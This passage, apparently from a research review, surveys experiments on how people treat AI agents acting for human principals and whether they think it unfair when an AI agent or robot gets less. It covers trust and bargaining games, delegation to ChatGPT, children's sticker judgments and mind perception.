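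A version of this game with a fair agent could help separate these explanations. Participants would read a record of their partner's earlier choices, know that nobody collects its points, and then decide whether to return its trust. If people had cooperated with fair agents for strategic reasons, they should treat a fair agent in this game no better than one that always cooperates. If they think a fair agent has earned fair treatment, they should return its trust about as often as they return a human's. For another group, a coin toss would make the first move, which would show how much of the sharing is habit.

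## Is a person treated worse when an AI agent acts for them?

The lecturer loses whatever their personal agent loses, so someone who shortchanges that agent can't argue that nobody is worse off, as they could with the university's database agent. If people still give a personal agent less than they would give its principal in person, they can't justify it by saying that a machine has no use for money.

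People give less when they deal with someone's AI agent instead of with the person. In experiments published between 2016 and 2026, the person represented mostly did between 5% and 20% worse. This drop is much smaller than the one von Schenk and colleagues found when nobody received a machine's earnings. In that case, non-selfish choices fell by about two-thirds.

### Five games with ChatGPT as a stand-in

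Of the 3,552 participants in the study by Dvorak and colleagues, 2,905 played five games for money. In each pair, one player had the support of a January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Depending on the treatment, either chance or that player determined whether ChatGPT would decide for them. The player received the resulting payoff even when ChatGPT made the decision. Their partner made two decisions, one in case the player decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

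| Partner's decision | Player decides | ChatGPT decides for the player |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trust game: trusts the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks the most common answer | 69% | 60% |

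All seven differences are statistically significant, but several have little to do with fairness. In the coordination game, both players choose one of five planets and earn more if they choose the same one. Neither player gains by treating the other badly, so the drop from 69% to 60% presumably reflects doubt about what ChatGPT would pick. Doubt could also explain why people trusted ChatGPT less and, in part, why they cooperated less.

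The amount returned in the trust game is again the best measure of fairness, because the second player moves last. Both players start with 5, and the first can send 2, which becomes 6. The second player then has 11 and the first has 3. People returned 8% less when ChatGPT had decided for the first player to trust them, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. In the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, where nobody received the AI agent's points, Americans were less than half as likely to return an AI agent's trust as a human's. Most of the mistreatment seems to be prevented when a real person receives the points, though the two experiments differ in other ways too.

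People also offered less in the ultimatum game and demanded very slightly more, which makes negotiations more likely to fail and leave both sides with nothing. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), estimated that if both players treated each other as they treated ChatGPT, average earnings would fall by 6%, with losses ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

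In the prisoner's dilemma, at least, principals lost more because of how ChatGPT played than because of how people treated it. Players earned 5 each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator 1. ChatGPT always cooperated. At the rates in the table, a person playing for themselves against another person would earn about 4.4 on average, but a principal represented by ChatGPT would earn about 3.0. If partners had cooperated with ChatGPT as often as with people, the principal would have earned 3.2. Of the 1.4 lost, partners' reactions account for only about 0.3 and ChatGPT's unconditional cooperation for the other 1.1. A newer delegate that defended its principal's interests might avoid most of this loss, but partners could still cooperate with it less than with a person.

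Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, and they reacted to it much as the others did. However, their experience was with an early chatbot, not an agent that had been handling someone's affairs for months.

### When nobody knows who decided

In other treatments, Dvorak and colleagues did not tell partners whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision. They summarised all seven decisions in an index from 0 to 1, where higher values generally mean higher payoffs. Partners who didn't know scored 0.71, at least as high as those who knew they were dealing with a person (0.69).

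Partners who were uncertain whether someone had delegated behaved as if they knew they were dealing with a person. This is surprising because participants expected many others to delegate, and they did delegate 41% of decisions in these treatments. The index was 0.63 when partners knew that someone had chosen to delegate and 0.71 when they knew that the person had kept the decision. If uncertain partners had weighted the two possibilities by their actual frequency, their index would have been about 0.68.

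The way the researchers asked may have made the measured penalty larger than it would be if partners met a single AI delegate and had no human to compare it with. Partners who knew about ChatGPT answered separately for a human and for ChatGPT, which invites people to distinguish between the two, while uncertain partners answered only once.

People who can hide that an AI agent is acting for them have a reason to do so. Participants delegated slightly more often when their partner wouldn't find out (41% of decisions, compared with 38%). The 647 participants who did not play tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. When they saw only the decisions, they did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma. When they could also read a written justification, they did better than chance in four of the five games. Requiring people to disclose that an AI agent is acting for them may be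 right for other reasons, but these results suggest that those who comply will be treated worse.

### Bargaining in groups of three

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) recruited 2,234 people in the United States and varied only whether the other players saw each of them labelled as "Human" or "AI". Players could see their opponents' labels but didn't know their own. Because all the players were human, the behaviour of AI agents could not affect the comparison.

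Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could decide the division by choosing the same one and holding it for ten seconds, and the third could join them. Each point's value started at 25.5p and fell steadily to zero, so delay hurt everyone. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and one randomly drawn round determined each player's bonus.

| In groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
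|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. They were a little more likely to be left out, and they got less when they were included. To see how much each of these contributed, we can multiply each difference by the average of the other quantity:

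0.859 × £0.123 + £0.935 × 0.047 = £0.106 + £0.044 = £0.150

Worse terms therefore account for about 71% of the gap and exclusion for 29%. (The total differs slightly from £0.154 because this calculation weights rounds equally rather than participants.) In experiments by Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues with the same bargaining rules, women earned less than men mainly because others left them out of agreements. Recording only who took part in an agreement would therefore miss most of the gap here, although it would catch most of the gender gap.

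The raw gap is a little hard to interpret because the players share one pot, so whatever one player loses another may gain. A cleaner comparison keeps the opponents the same and changes only the player's label. Being labelled human instead of AI was worth £0.147 a round against two opponents labelled human, and £0.100 against two labelled AI. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, but both estimates are clearly above zero.

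The lower pay began with the opening offers. Players labelled as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the supposed AI. The difference in earnings did not clearly change over ten rounds, although players had plenty of time to notice that the supposed AI bargained like a person.

Players labelled AI also earned £0.117 less than those labelled human in agreements that all three players accepted. Only two votes were needed, so the third player's share was partly a gift, though it may also have stopped that player from luring one of the others into a different deal. In two-player deals, where each needed the other's vote, people kept about as much with an AI-labelled partner (5.37 points) as with a human-labelled one (5.26). People may therefore give an AI agent nearly the usual share when they need its vote and less when they don't. The evidence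 is mixed, though, because human-labelled players still earned about £0.07 more than AI-labelled players in two-player deals.

### Why mentioning a principal changed so little

Half of the groups read that they might be playing with AI agents trained on human gameplay. In these groups, human-labelled players earned £0.160 more than AI-labelled players. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent, and in those groups human-labelled players earned £0.148 more.

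Godazgar and colleagues tested whether the two gaps were close enough to treat as equal. Before the experiment, they decided that a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations (£0.071) would be too small to matter. To pass, the 90% interval for the difference had to lie between −£0.071 and £0.071. It ran from −£0.072 to £0.057, so the test narrowly failed (p = 0.051). We therefore can't say that the description made no difference. Based on the wider 95% interval, delegation could have reduced the gap by up to £0.084, about half of it.

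This still conflicts with von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, in which naming a human beneficiary closed about 70% of the gap between human and machine partners. The same effect here would have reduced the gap by about £0.11, which is outside even the wider interval.

Part of the explanation may be that the supposedly autonomous agents did unusually well. The 17% penalty for delegates in group bargaining is close to the 19% drop in non-selfish choices that von Schenk and colleagues found for a machine whose earnings went to an uninvolved person. The results differ much more for machines that act for nobody. A dictator can give such a machine nothing without risk. In group bargaining, a player who offers an AI agent nothing may end up with nothing, because the agent can side with the third player. If the agent's vote already protects its share, there is less room for that share to rise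 when players learn that the agent acts for a person.

A human beneficiary can still affect how people bargain with an algorithm. Ozkes and colleagues found that people were more willing to give up money in ultimatum bargaining when a person received the algorithm's earnings.

Bargaining strategy can't explain the whole penalty. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked 194 Americans to divide 20 lottery tickets with either another participant or a computer agent deciding on another participant's behalf. People offered humans 7.13 tickets and agents 6.29, about 12% less. Each participant played both the ultimatum game and the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the offer is rejected. If people had offered agents less because they expected agents to accept less, the gap should have shrunk in the impunity game. There was no sign of this,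 though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest change. Each participant dealt with only humans or only agents, so the gap can't come from making offers to both.

The wording of the instructions may also matter. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants who would receive the machine's money. By Godazgar and colleagues' account, their participants read that other players might have delegated their decisions, but not who would be paid. Most people would probably guess that the principal gets the money. However, people who have to guess who gets a machine's earnings tend to choose the answer that suits them, and someone who wanted a larger share could have avoided thinking about the principal. Asking players afterwards who they thought received the AI's points would have helped to test this.

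With a third player, people can also favour one opponent over the other. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, 62.9% of their two-player deals were with the human, compared with 52.8% for AI-labelled players in the same position. Players didn't know their own label, so this difference must come from how the others treated them. A human opponent had a reason to return a human-labelled player's preference, but when the player was labelled AI, the human opponent saw two AI labels and had no such reason to favour either player.

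But people also offered AI agents less when there was no human to favour. With one opponent of each kind, opening offers to humans were about 0.80 points higher than offers to supposed AIs. When both opponents had the same label, the gap between offers to humans and offers to AIs was still about 0.49 points per opponent, roughly 60% as large, and the proposer kept the difference. In the university example, an allocator trained on such deals might put the lecturer behind a colleague who had asked in person, and might also give the lecturer too little time when nobody else was competing for it.

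### What an AI delegate may do for its principal

A principal may also be worse off if people judge an AI delegate's decisions more harshly than the same decisions by a person. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this in two norm-elicitation experiments. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it was for a dictator to give away each amount from £0 to £10. In the second, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. The table shows how ratings changed when a language model made the split or the offer on someone's behalf. Adjacent answers on the rating scale are 0.67 apart.

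| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Making this split as dictator | Rejecting this offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Respondents rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice for both people and language models. However, they rated every division in which the other player got £7 or less as less appropriate when a model made it. The largest change, −0.21, is what we would see if about three in ten respondents had chosen the next answer down. Even the equal split was rated lower, so respondents seem to have objected partly to a machine making the decision. They objected more to selfish divisions than to generous ones, so a principal can't expect to escape blame by having a model keep most of the money for them.

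The results on rejection need some care. In their abstract, Niszczota and Antoniou report that it is more appropriate to reject offers from machines than from humans. In their discussion, they report no difference for low offers. Both statements fit the data, because the average difference comes from generous offers. For offers of 6 to 10, rejecting a model's offer was reliably more appropriate than rejecting a person's. For offers of 0 to 5, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. (A second table in the paper shows the opposite signs only because it subtracts the model's ratings from the human ones.)

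People think rejecting a low offer from someone's AI delegate, such as 3 out of 10, is about as appropriate as rejecting the same offer from that person directly. Norms therefore don't explain why some experiments found people more willing to accept low offers from machines.

It is less clear why people should be freer to reject a generous offer. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that when a delegate offers 8 out of 10, the offer seems unfair to its own principal, who is left with 2. But rejecting the offer leaves the principal with nothing, which is worse for them. Respondents may instead have thought the offer was probably a mistake and that it was decent not to profit from it. Asking whether the responder should be able to send the offer back for correction would help separate these explanations.

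The second experiment also covered language models that respond to offers. Overall, respondents thought it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on its principal's behalf as for the principal to reject it directly. People seem to accept an AI delegate more readily when it rejects a bad deal for its principal than when it imposes a division on someone else.

### Blame for using AI, or distance from the person?

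Some people may treat the person an AI agent acts for worse because they disapprove of leaving a decision to a machine. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, found that many people will pay to punish someone for using a language model. In the first stage of their experiment, workers counted emojis in pictures and could earn a £1 bonus. Some could look up a language model's answers, which were always correct. In the second stage, 491 people in the UK each received 40p and could spend it on reducing the workers' bonuses, by 5p for every penny spent.

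On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to the language model. This share rose steadily with the number of tasks the worker had used the model for, reaching 36% when the worker had used it for all five. At that level, participants gave up about 7p of their own money to take away 36p, and gained nothing from it. Individual responses varied a lot, and at least half of participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus of a worker who had used the model for all five tasks. Participants who often used language models themselves increased their punishment less as a worker's use rose.

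Hiding their use of the model did not fully protect workers either. Workers who reported not using it at all lost 11.5% of their bonus, compared with 9.7% when others could see that they hadn't used it, apparently because participants suspected some of them of lying. The difference is small, but it contrasts with the ChatGPT experiment, where partners who were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or a machine behaved just as they did with a person.

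These workers were not principals in the usual sense, because nobody negotiated with their language model. The complaint against them was specifically that they had earned full pay while skipping the work. A lecturer whose agent requests computing time has not obviously gained anything undeserved. The experiment shows that people can object to someone's use of AI strongly enough to pay to act on it, but not that they do so whenever an AI agent acts for that person.

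The experiment with ChatGPT tests this more directly, because in some treatments the principal had no choice about delegating. When chance handed the decision to ChatGPT, the payoff index was still lower than for a human partner (0.65 compared with 0.69), which blame for delegating can't explain. When principals had chosen to delegate, the gap was wider (0.63 compared with 0.71), but about half of the widening came from better treatment of partners who had kept the decision. Dvorak and colleagues found that people were not significantly less generous to principals who chose to delegate than to those assigned to ChatGPT by chance. Blame may add to the penalty, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

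De Melo and colleagues favour the explanation, also raised by von Schenk and colleagues, that an agent in the middle makes its principal seem more distant. They suggest that designers could reduce the penalty by making the principal more visible. The ChatGPT experiment included a weak test of a similar idea. Some players answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as a person with those preferences would. Partners knew this and thought ChatGPT represented the player somewhat better, but they treated the player no better. However, they never saw the player's answers, so the player may have seemed as distant as before.

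If distance is the cause, people should also offer less to a human representative, such as a lawyer or an assistant, than to the client in person, and the penalty would have little to do with AI. A follow-up experiment by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017), included human representatives, but it studied the people doing the delegating. The 145 participants received offers of only 2 or 3 lottery tickets out of 20. Those who responded directly accepted 53% of the time. Those who gave instructions in advance accepted less often, at almost the same rate whether they instructed a computer agent (37%) or another person (38%).

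On the principal's side, then, the effect came from having to decide in advance rather than from having a machine carry out the decision. Nobody in the experiments with ChatGPT, the groups of three or the lottery tickets in 2016 faced a human representative, so we don't know how much of the penalty is specific to AI. The trust game could easily include that comparison by having participants return money after a trusting move by the other player, by a person acting for that player, or by an AI agent acting for that player. If participants returned the same reduced amount after a move by either representative, the lecturer would lose as much by sending an assistant as by sending an AI agent.

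## Do people find it unfair when an AI agent is the one left worst off?

Many people seem to object when an AI agent gets less than everyone else, but they object less than they would for a human. The evidence comes from a few small studies in which children judged who should get a sticker, adults judged how a person should share with a robot, and players of a ball game saw someone leave out an AI player. The university's allocator has a harder choice, between a human and an AI agent that may be worse off. No published experiment seems to have tested how people with nothing to gain would make that choice while varying how badly off each party was.

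### How people choose between other people

When both recipients are human, uninvolved people tend to do what is best for the worse-off one. In the drink experiment by Gates and colleagues, 36 participants acted as a hotel manager and chose one drink for two guests in each of 20 problems. Their choices served maximin, the rule of benefiting the worse-off guest as much as possible, by 19.7 standard errors more than random choices would. The figures were 11.2 for total benefit and 10.9 for equality. The order was much the same when a robot served the drinks, whether the guests were friends or strangers.

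The guests were always human. The numbers in each problem stood for how much a guest would enjoy a drink, and people may not think a database agent enjoys anything. Gates and colleagues also left need out of the task to keep it simple, so the experiment shows concern for the less happy guest but didn't test concern for a guest in need.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had people choose a rule for an AI assistant. Across five studies, 2,508 participants each joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with some members in dense fields and others in sparse ones. The participant decided whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the densest fields. (The researchers call the first rule prioritarian, but it is closer to maximin.) Some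 participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose without knowing, behind what Rawls called a "veil of ignorance".

In the larger of the two initial studies, people behind the veil had 2.6 times the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. This seems to conflict with the drink experiment, where a veil had the opposite effect. When participants in that experiment learned they were one of the guests but not which one, total benefit (8.7) slightly overtook maximin (7.8).

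The two experiments used different comparison groups, which may explain the conflict. Both tested people behind the veil, but Gates and colleagues compared them with people who had no stake, while Weidinger and colleagues used people who knew which rule would benefit them more. Both results fit a pattern in which people favour the worst-off most when they have no stake, less when they don't know their own position, and least when they do. The tasks were very different, so this is only a plausible reading, but it suggests that uninvolved judges are the right people to ask about AI agents.

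Support for the worst-off also depends on the wording and the options. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the outcomes, the veil had no detectable effect. People may respond partly to the word "disadvantaged", and it is unclear whether they would use that word for software. The researchers also offered only two rules. They cite earlier work by Frohlich and colleagues in which people liked a compromise that guaranteed the worst-off a minimum and maximized the total beyond that.

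### When the other players are bots

In four of the five studies, participants thought the other members of their group were human, but all of them were programs. In the other study, 253 participants learned before choosing that the other members were programs. The veil of ignorance still raised the odds of helping the most disadvantaged players by a factor of 4.5 (95% interval 1.4 to 16.8).

These odds don't establish that people give priority to the worst-off among bots. Each participant had a one-in-four chance of getting the worst field, so a rule that helped the disadvantaged also insured the participant against that outcome. The odds also compare people with and without the veil, so we can't use them to determine whether people chose this rule less often for bots than for humans.

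Weidinger and colleagues doubt that caution explains the choices. Among participants who knew they were playing with bots and chose behind the veil, attitudes to risk accounted for about 9% of the variation in choices, and mentions of fairness for about 30%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and it is easy to call a choice fair when explaining why one helped the disadvantaged. People behind the veil also mentioned fairness less often with bots than with supposed humans.

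Answers to a follow-up question suggest that participants chose the rule as insurance for themselves when the others were bots. After the harvest, participants got a new field and said whether they would choose the same rule again. Someone who had wanted insurance would have no reason to keep the rule once it cost them money, but someone who thought the worst-off deserved help would. In the first study, where the others seemed to be human, people who had chosen behind the veil had 8.6 times the odds of keeping a rule that now worked against them, compared with those who hadn't. With known bots, the researchers found no significant difference between these groups. The two studies were about the same size, but few participants in either had a rule that now worked against them, so the contrast is weak evidence.

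### Electricity, money and food

Potinteu and colleagues asked people who would get no share themselves to judge how a person should divide resources with a robot. The first study had 117 participants and covered money and access to electricity. The second had 310 and added food and electronic tools. On average, participants preferred that the person share nothing in only about 24% of responses. By comparison, when Dev and colleagues asked students playing with real money whether they wanted to give a robot anything, the students said no in about 61% of cases.

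The gap between 24% and 61% fits other evidence that people are more generous to robots when the resources belong to someone else. But we can't tell how much of the support was specific to robots without knowing what the same people would have said about a human or an inanimate object such as a rock.

Participants supported sharing electricity with robots more than sharing money. In the second study, they favoured sharing electronic tools more than electricity, and food less. This is probably because a robot can use electricity but not food, and money helps it only if someone spends it for the robot. If so, people may be applying the same standard to robots and humans, that recipients should get what they can use. Dictator games nearly always use money, so their results would then understate what people think a machine should get.

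The ranking doesn't fit need perfectly. Tools got more support than electricity, even though a robot stops working without electricity and can usually manage without another tool. People may have matched electronic things with an electronic recipient. What the human gives up could also matter, since a person who shares money or food has less of it, while a person who shares access to a socket still has electricity. Participants who considered robots more trustworthy also preferred to share larger amounts, though trustworthiness has nothing to do with how much a robot needs. A better test of need would keep the resource the same and compare a robot whose battery is nearly flat with one that is fully charged.

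People can imagine a robot with an unmet need. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, had 442 US residents write short stories about humans treating a robot well or badly. In one, the robot is charging at an open power outlet when a man sends it away and plugs in his phone. In another, a person cuts ahead of the robot in a queue because it "isn't real", and someone else steps in. Some participants described robots as disadvantaged from the start, so that fairness required people to favour them, which is close to a prioritarian view.

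But Banks asked participants what fair or unfair treatment of a robot would look like, and she excluded answers that rejected the idea altogether. So the stories show what people mean by unfairness to a robot when they are willing to imagine it, but not how many people believe a robot can be treated unfairly.

### Children and the last sticker

The most direct evidence on whether people find it unfair for a machine to get less comes from children. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023) tested 273 children aged 4 to 9. An experimenter explained that two characters, a child and either another child or a robot, had done a good job of clearing up around the house, but that only one sticker was left as a prize. She could throw it away or give it to the first child, which she did, so the other character got nothing.

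The children rated the decision from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (very fair), and also rated how mad the loser would be. In the first experiment, 139 American children saw a picture of the robot and judged only one version of the story. The average fairness rating was 1.53 when a child lost out and 2.05 when a robot did. In the second experiment, 134 Israeli children first watched a video of the robot moving stiffly and then judged both versions. Their average ratings were 1.84 for the child and 2.37 for the robot, nearly the same gap as in the first experiment.

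On average, then, children thought it was fairer for the robot to lose out, but still somewhat unfair. The averages hide a large difference between age groups in the second experiment:

| Age | Fairness if a child loses | Fairness if a robot loses | Expected anger, child | Expected anger, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| 8–9 | 1.49 | 2.78 | 3.59 | 1.78 |

The youngest children barely distinguished between the two losers. The oldest thought the robot would mind much less, and on average they rated its treatment on the fair side of the scale. Ayalon and colleagues suggest that younger children may attribute human qualities to objects more readily and apply fairness too widely.

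In the first experiment, children expected the robot to be about as angry as a child (3.17 compared with 3.28), but they still rated its treatment as fairer. Some of them may have thought that the robot would mind but that this mattered less. This makes it less clear that older children consider the unequal treatment fair because they think the robot doesn't mind. However, anger is only a rough guide to how well or badly something goes for a robot, and the researchers didn't test whether the same children gave both answers.

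The task also has little to do with priority for the worst-off. The loser could not have had the sticker, so throwing it away would have helped nobody. A prioritarian would give it to the child, who gains while no one loses. Maximin doesn't favour either option, since the worst-off party ends up with nothing both times. Of the rules introduced earlier, only equality gives a reason to throw the sticker away. Merit may have mattered too, because both characters had done the work. The children may have been objecting to the robot getting no prize for the same work as the child.

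Many children were nevertheless willing to waste the sticker. In the first experiment, 41% said the experimenter should take it back and throw it away when a robot had lost out, compared with 58% when a child had. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but a similar one in the second experiment was significant. Some children may only have been agreeing with an adult's suggestion. In an earlier study by Shaw and Olson, which Ayalon and colleagues cite, children gave the extra item to the child when the other recipient was a box. Children seem to treat a robot as having a stronger claim than a box, though a weaker one than a child.

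### Leaving out an AI player

Children in the sticker experiments gave a verdict, whereas Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024), in *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, looked at what 244 adults did when they saw a human treat an AI agent unfairly. Participants played Cyberball, an online ball-passing game, with a human and an AI agent. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* reports that in some games the human passed the ball to the agent a fair number of times, and in others only to the participant.

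Participants compensated the excluded agent by throwing it the ball more often, and they felt more sympathy for it. Every throw to the agent was one the human player didn't get, so participants were favouring the agent over a human who hadn't been excluded. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing people putting a worse-off AI agent ahead of a better-off human.

But a turn with an imaginary ball is worth very little, and the participants gave up nothing. Passing to everyone may also be a habit people bring to any ball game. Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk describe the response as mindless. They compared their results with earlier research on excluded humans rather than running a human version of the experiment, so it can't show whether people compensate an AI agent as much as they would a person.

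Participants did not think less of the human who had excluded the agent, although people usually do when the victim is human. This suggests that they did not think the human had wronged anyone. People also feel sympathy without blame when someone has bad luck, for instance when rain ruins a holiday. Someone who responds this way can still give priority to the worst-off, because that priority depends on how badly off someone is and not only on whose fault it is. But people who are kind to an AI agent may not call an allocator unfair for neglecting it.

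Younger adults were less likely to include the agent. In the sticker study, the older children treated robots and humans most differently. These findings need not conflict, because children learn what robots are as they grow up, and today's young adults may have had more experience of AI agents than older adults. Neither study followed people over time, so it is too early to predict whether concern for excluded AI agents will fade.

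### The missing experiment

A direct test would independently vary whether a recipient is a human or an AI agent and how badly off it is. The follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues came close, because students gave a robot more after a warning that it might be scrapped. But they were sharing their own imaginary money with one recipient at a time, so they never had to choose between a needy robot and a human.

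Other studies don't answer the question either, for different reasons. *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* used a dictator game to measure generosity after participants had watched events from a robot's perspective. The choice of perspective affected how they treated a robot but not how they treated a human. But the researchers varied the viewpoint, not the recipient's need. Recent work on dividing resources mostly compares AI systems' fairness judgments with people's. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), for example, found that both people and language models were most likely to call a division fair if it was envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share. That finding is useful for designing a system that divides resources, but it doesn't show what people think a machine should receive.

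There is good evidence that uninvolved people often favour the worst-off human, and some evidence that they care whether a robot is left out or can use what it gets. It is unknown whether they would give a worse-off AI agent priority over a human.

### Three reasons to put the human first

Suppose someone did run this experiment and most people chose the human. We still wouldn't know why. In the earlier case where A has 4 units and B has 9, the square-root rule favoured giving 5 units to A (a gain of 1.00) over giving 6 to B (0.87). If A is an AI agent, a prioritarian could favour B for any of these reasons:

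| What the judge thinks about the AI agent | AI agent's gain | Human's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can go well or badly for it | 0 | 0.87 |
| Its gains count half as much as a human's | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Its gains count fully, but being badly off gives it no extra claim | 5 units | 6 units |

A person who thinks nothing can go well or badly for the agent is making a factual assumption, and on that assumption the agent has no level of welfare to rank. The older children's answers fit this explanation, as does the effect of Chen and colleagues' warning, which gave people a reason to think something was at stake for the robot.

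If that were the whole explanation, people should treat an AI agent much more like a human once they believe it has experiences. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews evidence that people grant more moral consideration and protection to AI systems that have experiences than to AI systems in general, but the increase is smaller than one might expect. This suggests that some people also think machines matter less than humans, even if they have experiences. The evidence is not conclusive, because survey participants may find it hard to take the idea of a feeling machine seriously, even when asked to.

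A judge who discounts the agent's gains accepts that it can be badly off but gives it less moral weight. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a survey with two questions about a view of this kind called "substratism", the idea that AIs fundamentally count for less than humans and other biological intelligences. People can agree with that idea without saying how much less AIs count, so their agreement doesn't settle who should get the benefit in the example.

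People could also count an AI agent's gains in full and still think that priority for the worst-off applies only among humans. They might see that priority as something members of a community owe one another, not as a rule for everything that can gain or lose. They would then just compare 5 units with 6. The thesis on robots and rocks, *Human versus robot recipients in dictator games*, supports something similar when it concludes that participants had decided that the sharing norm does not apply to machines. But it also finds that people's decisions about whether to share at all are consistent with a wish to avoid harm. People who give a robot nothing may therefore be limiting the norm to humans, or they may be making the factual assumption about welfare, that a robot can't be harmed.

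People may well have different reasons, which would lead to different policies. Suppose the allocator has put the database agent last for thirty nights in a row. Someone who thinks nothing can go badly for the agent would consider thirty nights no worse than one. Someone who gives the agent's gains less weight would consider its claim weak at first but stronger as it falls further behind, and the claim could eventually outweigh a student's minor convenience. Someone who gives priority to the worst off only among humans would still count the work the agent could do tonight, but wouldn't think the thirty lost nights strengthen its claim. To distinguish these views, researchers would have to vary how badly off the agent is separately from how much it stands to gain.

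## Why do people treat AI agents differently?

People might shortchange an AI agent because they think it can't feel anything, or because it has no use for the money. They might see it as an outsider, or expect it to behave differently from a person. Or they might think the norm of sharing covers only people. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, especially when a person bears the agent's losses.

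| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't feel | More sharing with agents that seem to feel, and equal treatment when a person bears the loss | A weak link between human-likeness and gifts. A smaller gap remains when a person bears the loss |
| It doesn't need the resource | More sharing when it can use the resource, and equal treatment when a person gets the money | More sharing in both cases, but not fully equal treatment |
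| It is an outsider | Worse treatment even when fairness is free or a person gets the money | No extra bias when fairness was free, but lower offers in group bargaining |
| People expect it to behave differently | Equal treatment once people know what it has done | A large gap in the United States even then |
| The sharing norm doesn't apply | Fewer people give, but those who do give the usual amount | This pattern in gifts to robots, with little evidence on other AI agents |

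### Guilt

People feel less guilty about exploiting a machine than a person, as de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) reported in *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. An earlier paper, *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015), distinguishes guilt from envy. Economists often use "guilt" for the dislike of having more than someone else (aheadness aversion) and "envy" for the dislike of having less (behindness aversion). Von Schenk and colleagues later found a similar difference between the two.

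The evidence on guilt is fairly consistent. Zhou and colleagues grouped guilt with moral acts and intentions, and the results of the eight studies in that group varied no more than we would expect by chance. The data from those studies were about 1,700 times more likely if people engage less morally with machines than if they don't.

But low guilt needs an explanation too. People usually feel guilty when they think someone has lost out because of them, and in the trust game with robots, investors who gave little felt guiltier when there was a person behind the robot. Some of the explanations in the table probably lead people to treat machines worse by reducing guilt, so low guilt is probably not a separate reason.

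### The ability to feel and the ability to act

Psychologists distinguish two parts of having a mind. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency includes self-control, memory and morality. Gray et al. found these two dimensions in people's ratings of humans and other entities, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Roughly, we can wrong something that has experience and blame something that has agency. If people think this way, describing an AI agent as having intentions should have more effect on how readily they punish it than on how much they give it.

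*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested part of this idea by randomly varying how able a machine seemed to plan and act (agency) and to feel (experience). Participants judged machines more as they judged humans when the machines seemed to have more agency, but not when they seemed to have more experience. However, participants were judging what machines did, so the experiment can't show whether people would be more generous to a machine that seemed able to feel.

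Karpus and colleagues described their AI agent as reasoning much like a human, but most American participants still exploited its trust. The researchers didn't vary how much agency the description suggested, so participants might have treated a simpler program even worse.

The study of 18 robots by Dev and colleagues provides more evidence about gifts. Participants answered twelve questions about each robot, and the researchers combined the answers into three scores. Human-likeness covered whether the robot could feel emotions, plan its own actions and look or think like a person. Likeability covered friendliness, creepiness and similar impressions. Social function covered whether participants would let the robot vacuum, cook or look after their family.

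Scores for likeability, human-likeness and social function all predicted gifts, but likeability mattered most. In the pooled data from three of the four studies, a robot that scored one standard deviation higher on likeability got about 12% more of the sum. The same increase in human-likeness or social function brought only 4% or 5% more. A one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds that participants gave anything at all by about 7.7 for likeability, 2.8 for social function and 1.3 for human-likeness. Participants liked the robot dog Aibo and the toy-like robot Miko 2 more than the humanlike Sophia.

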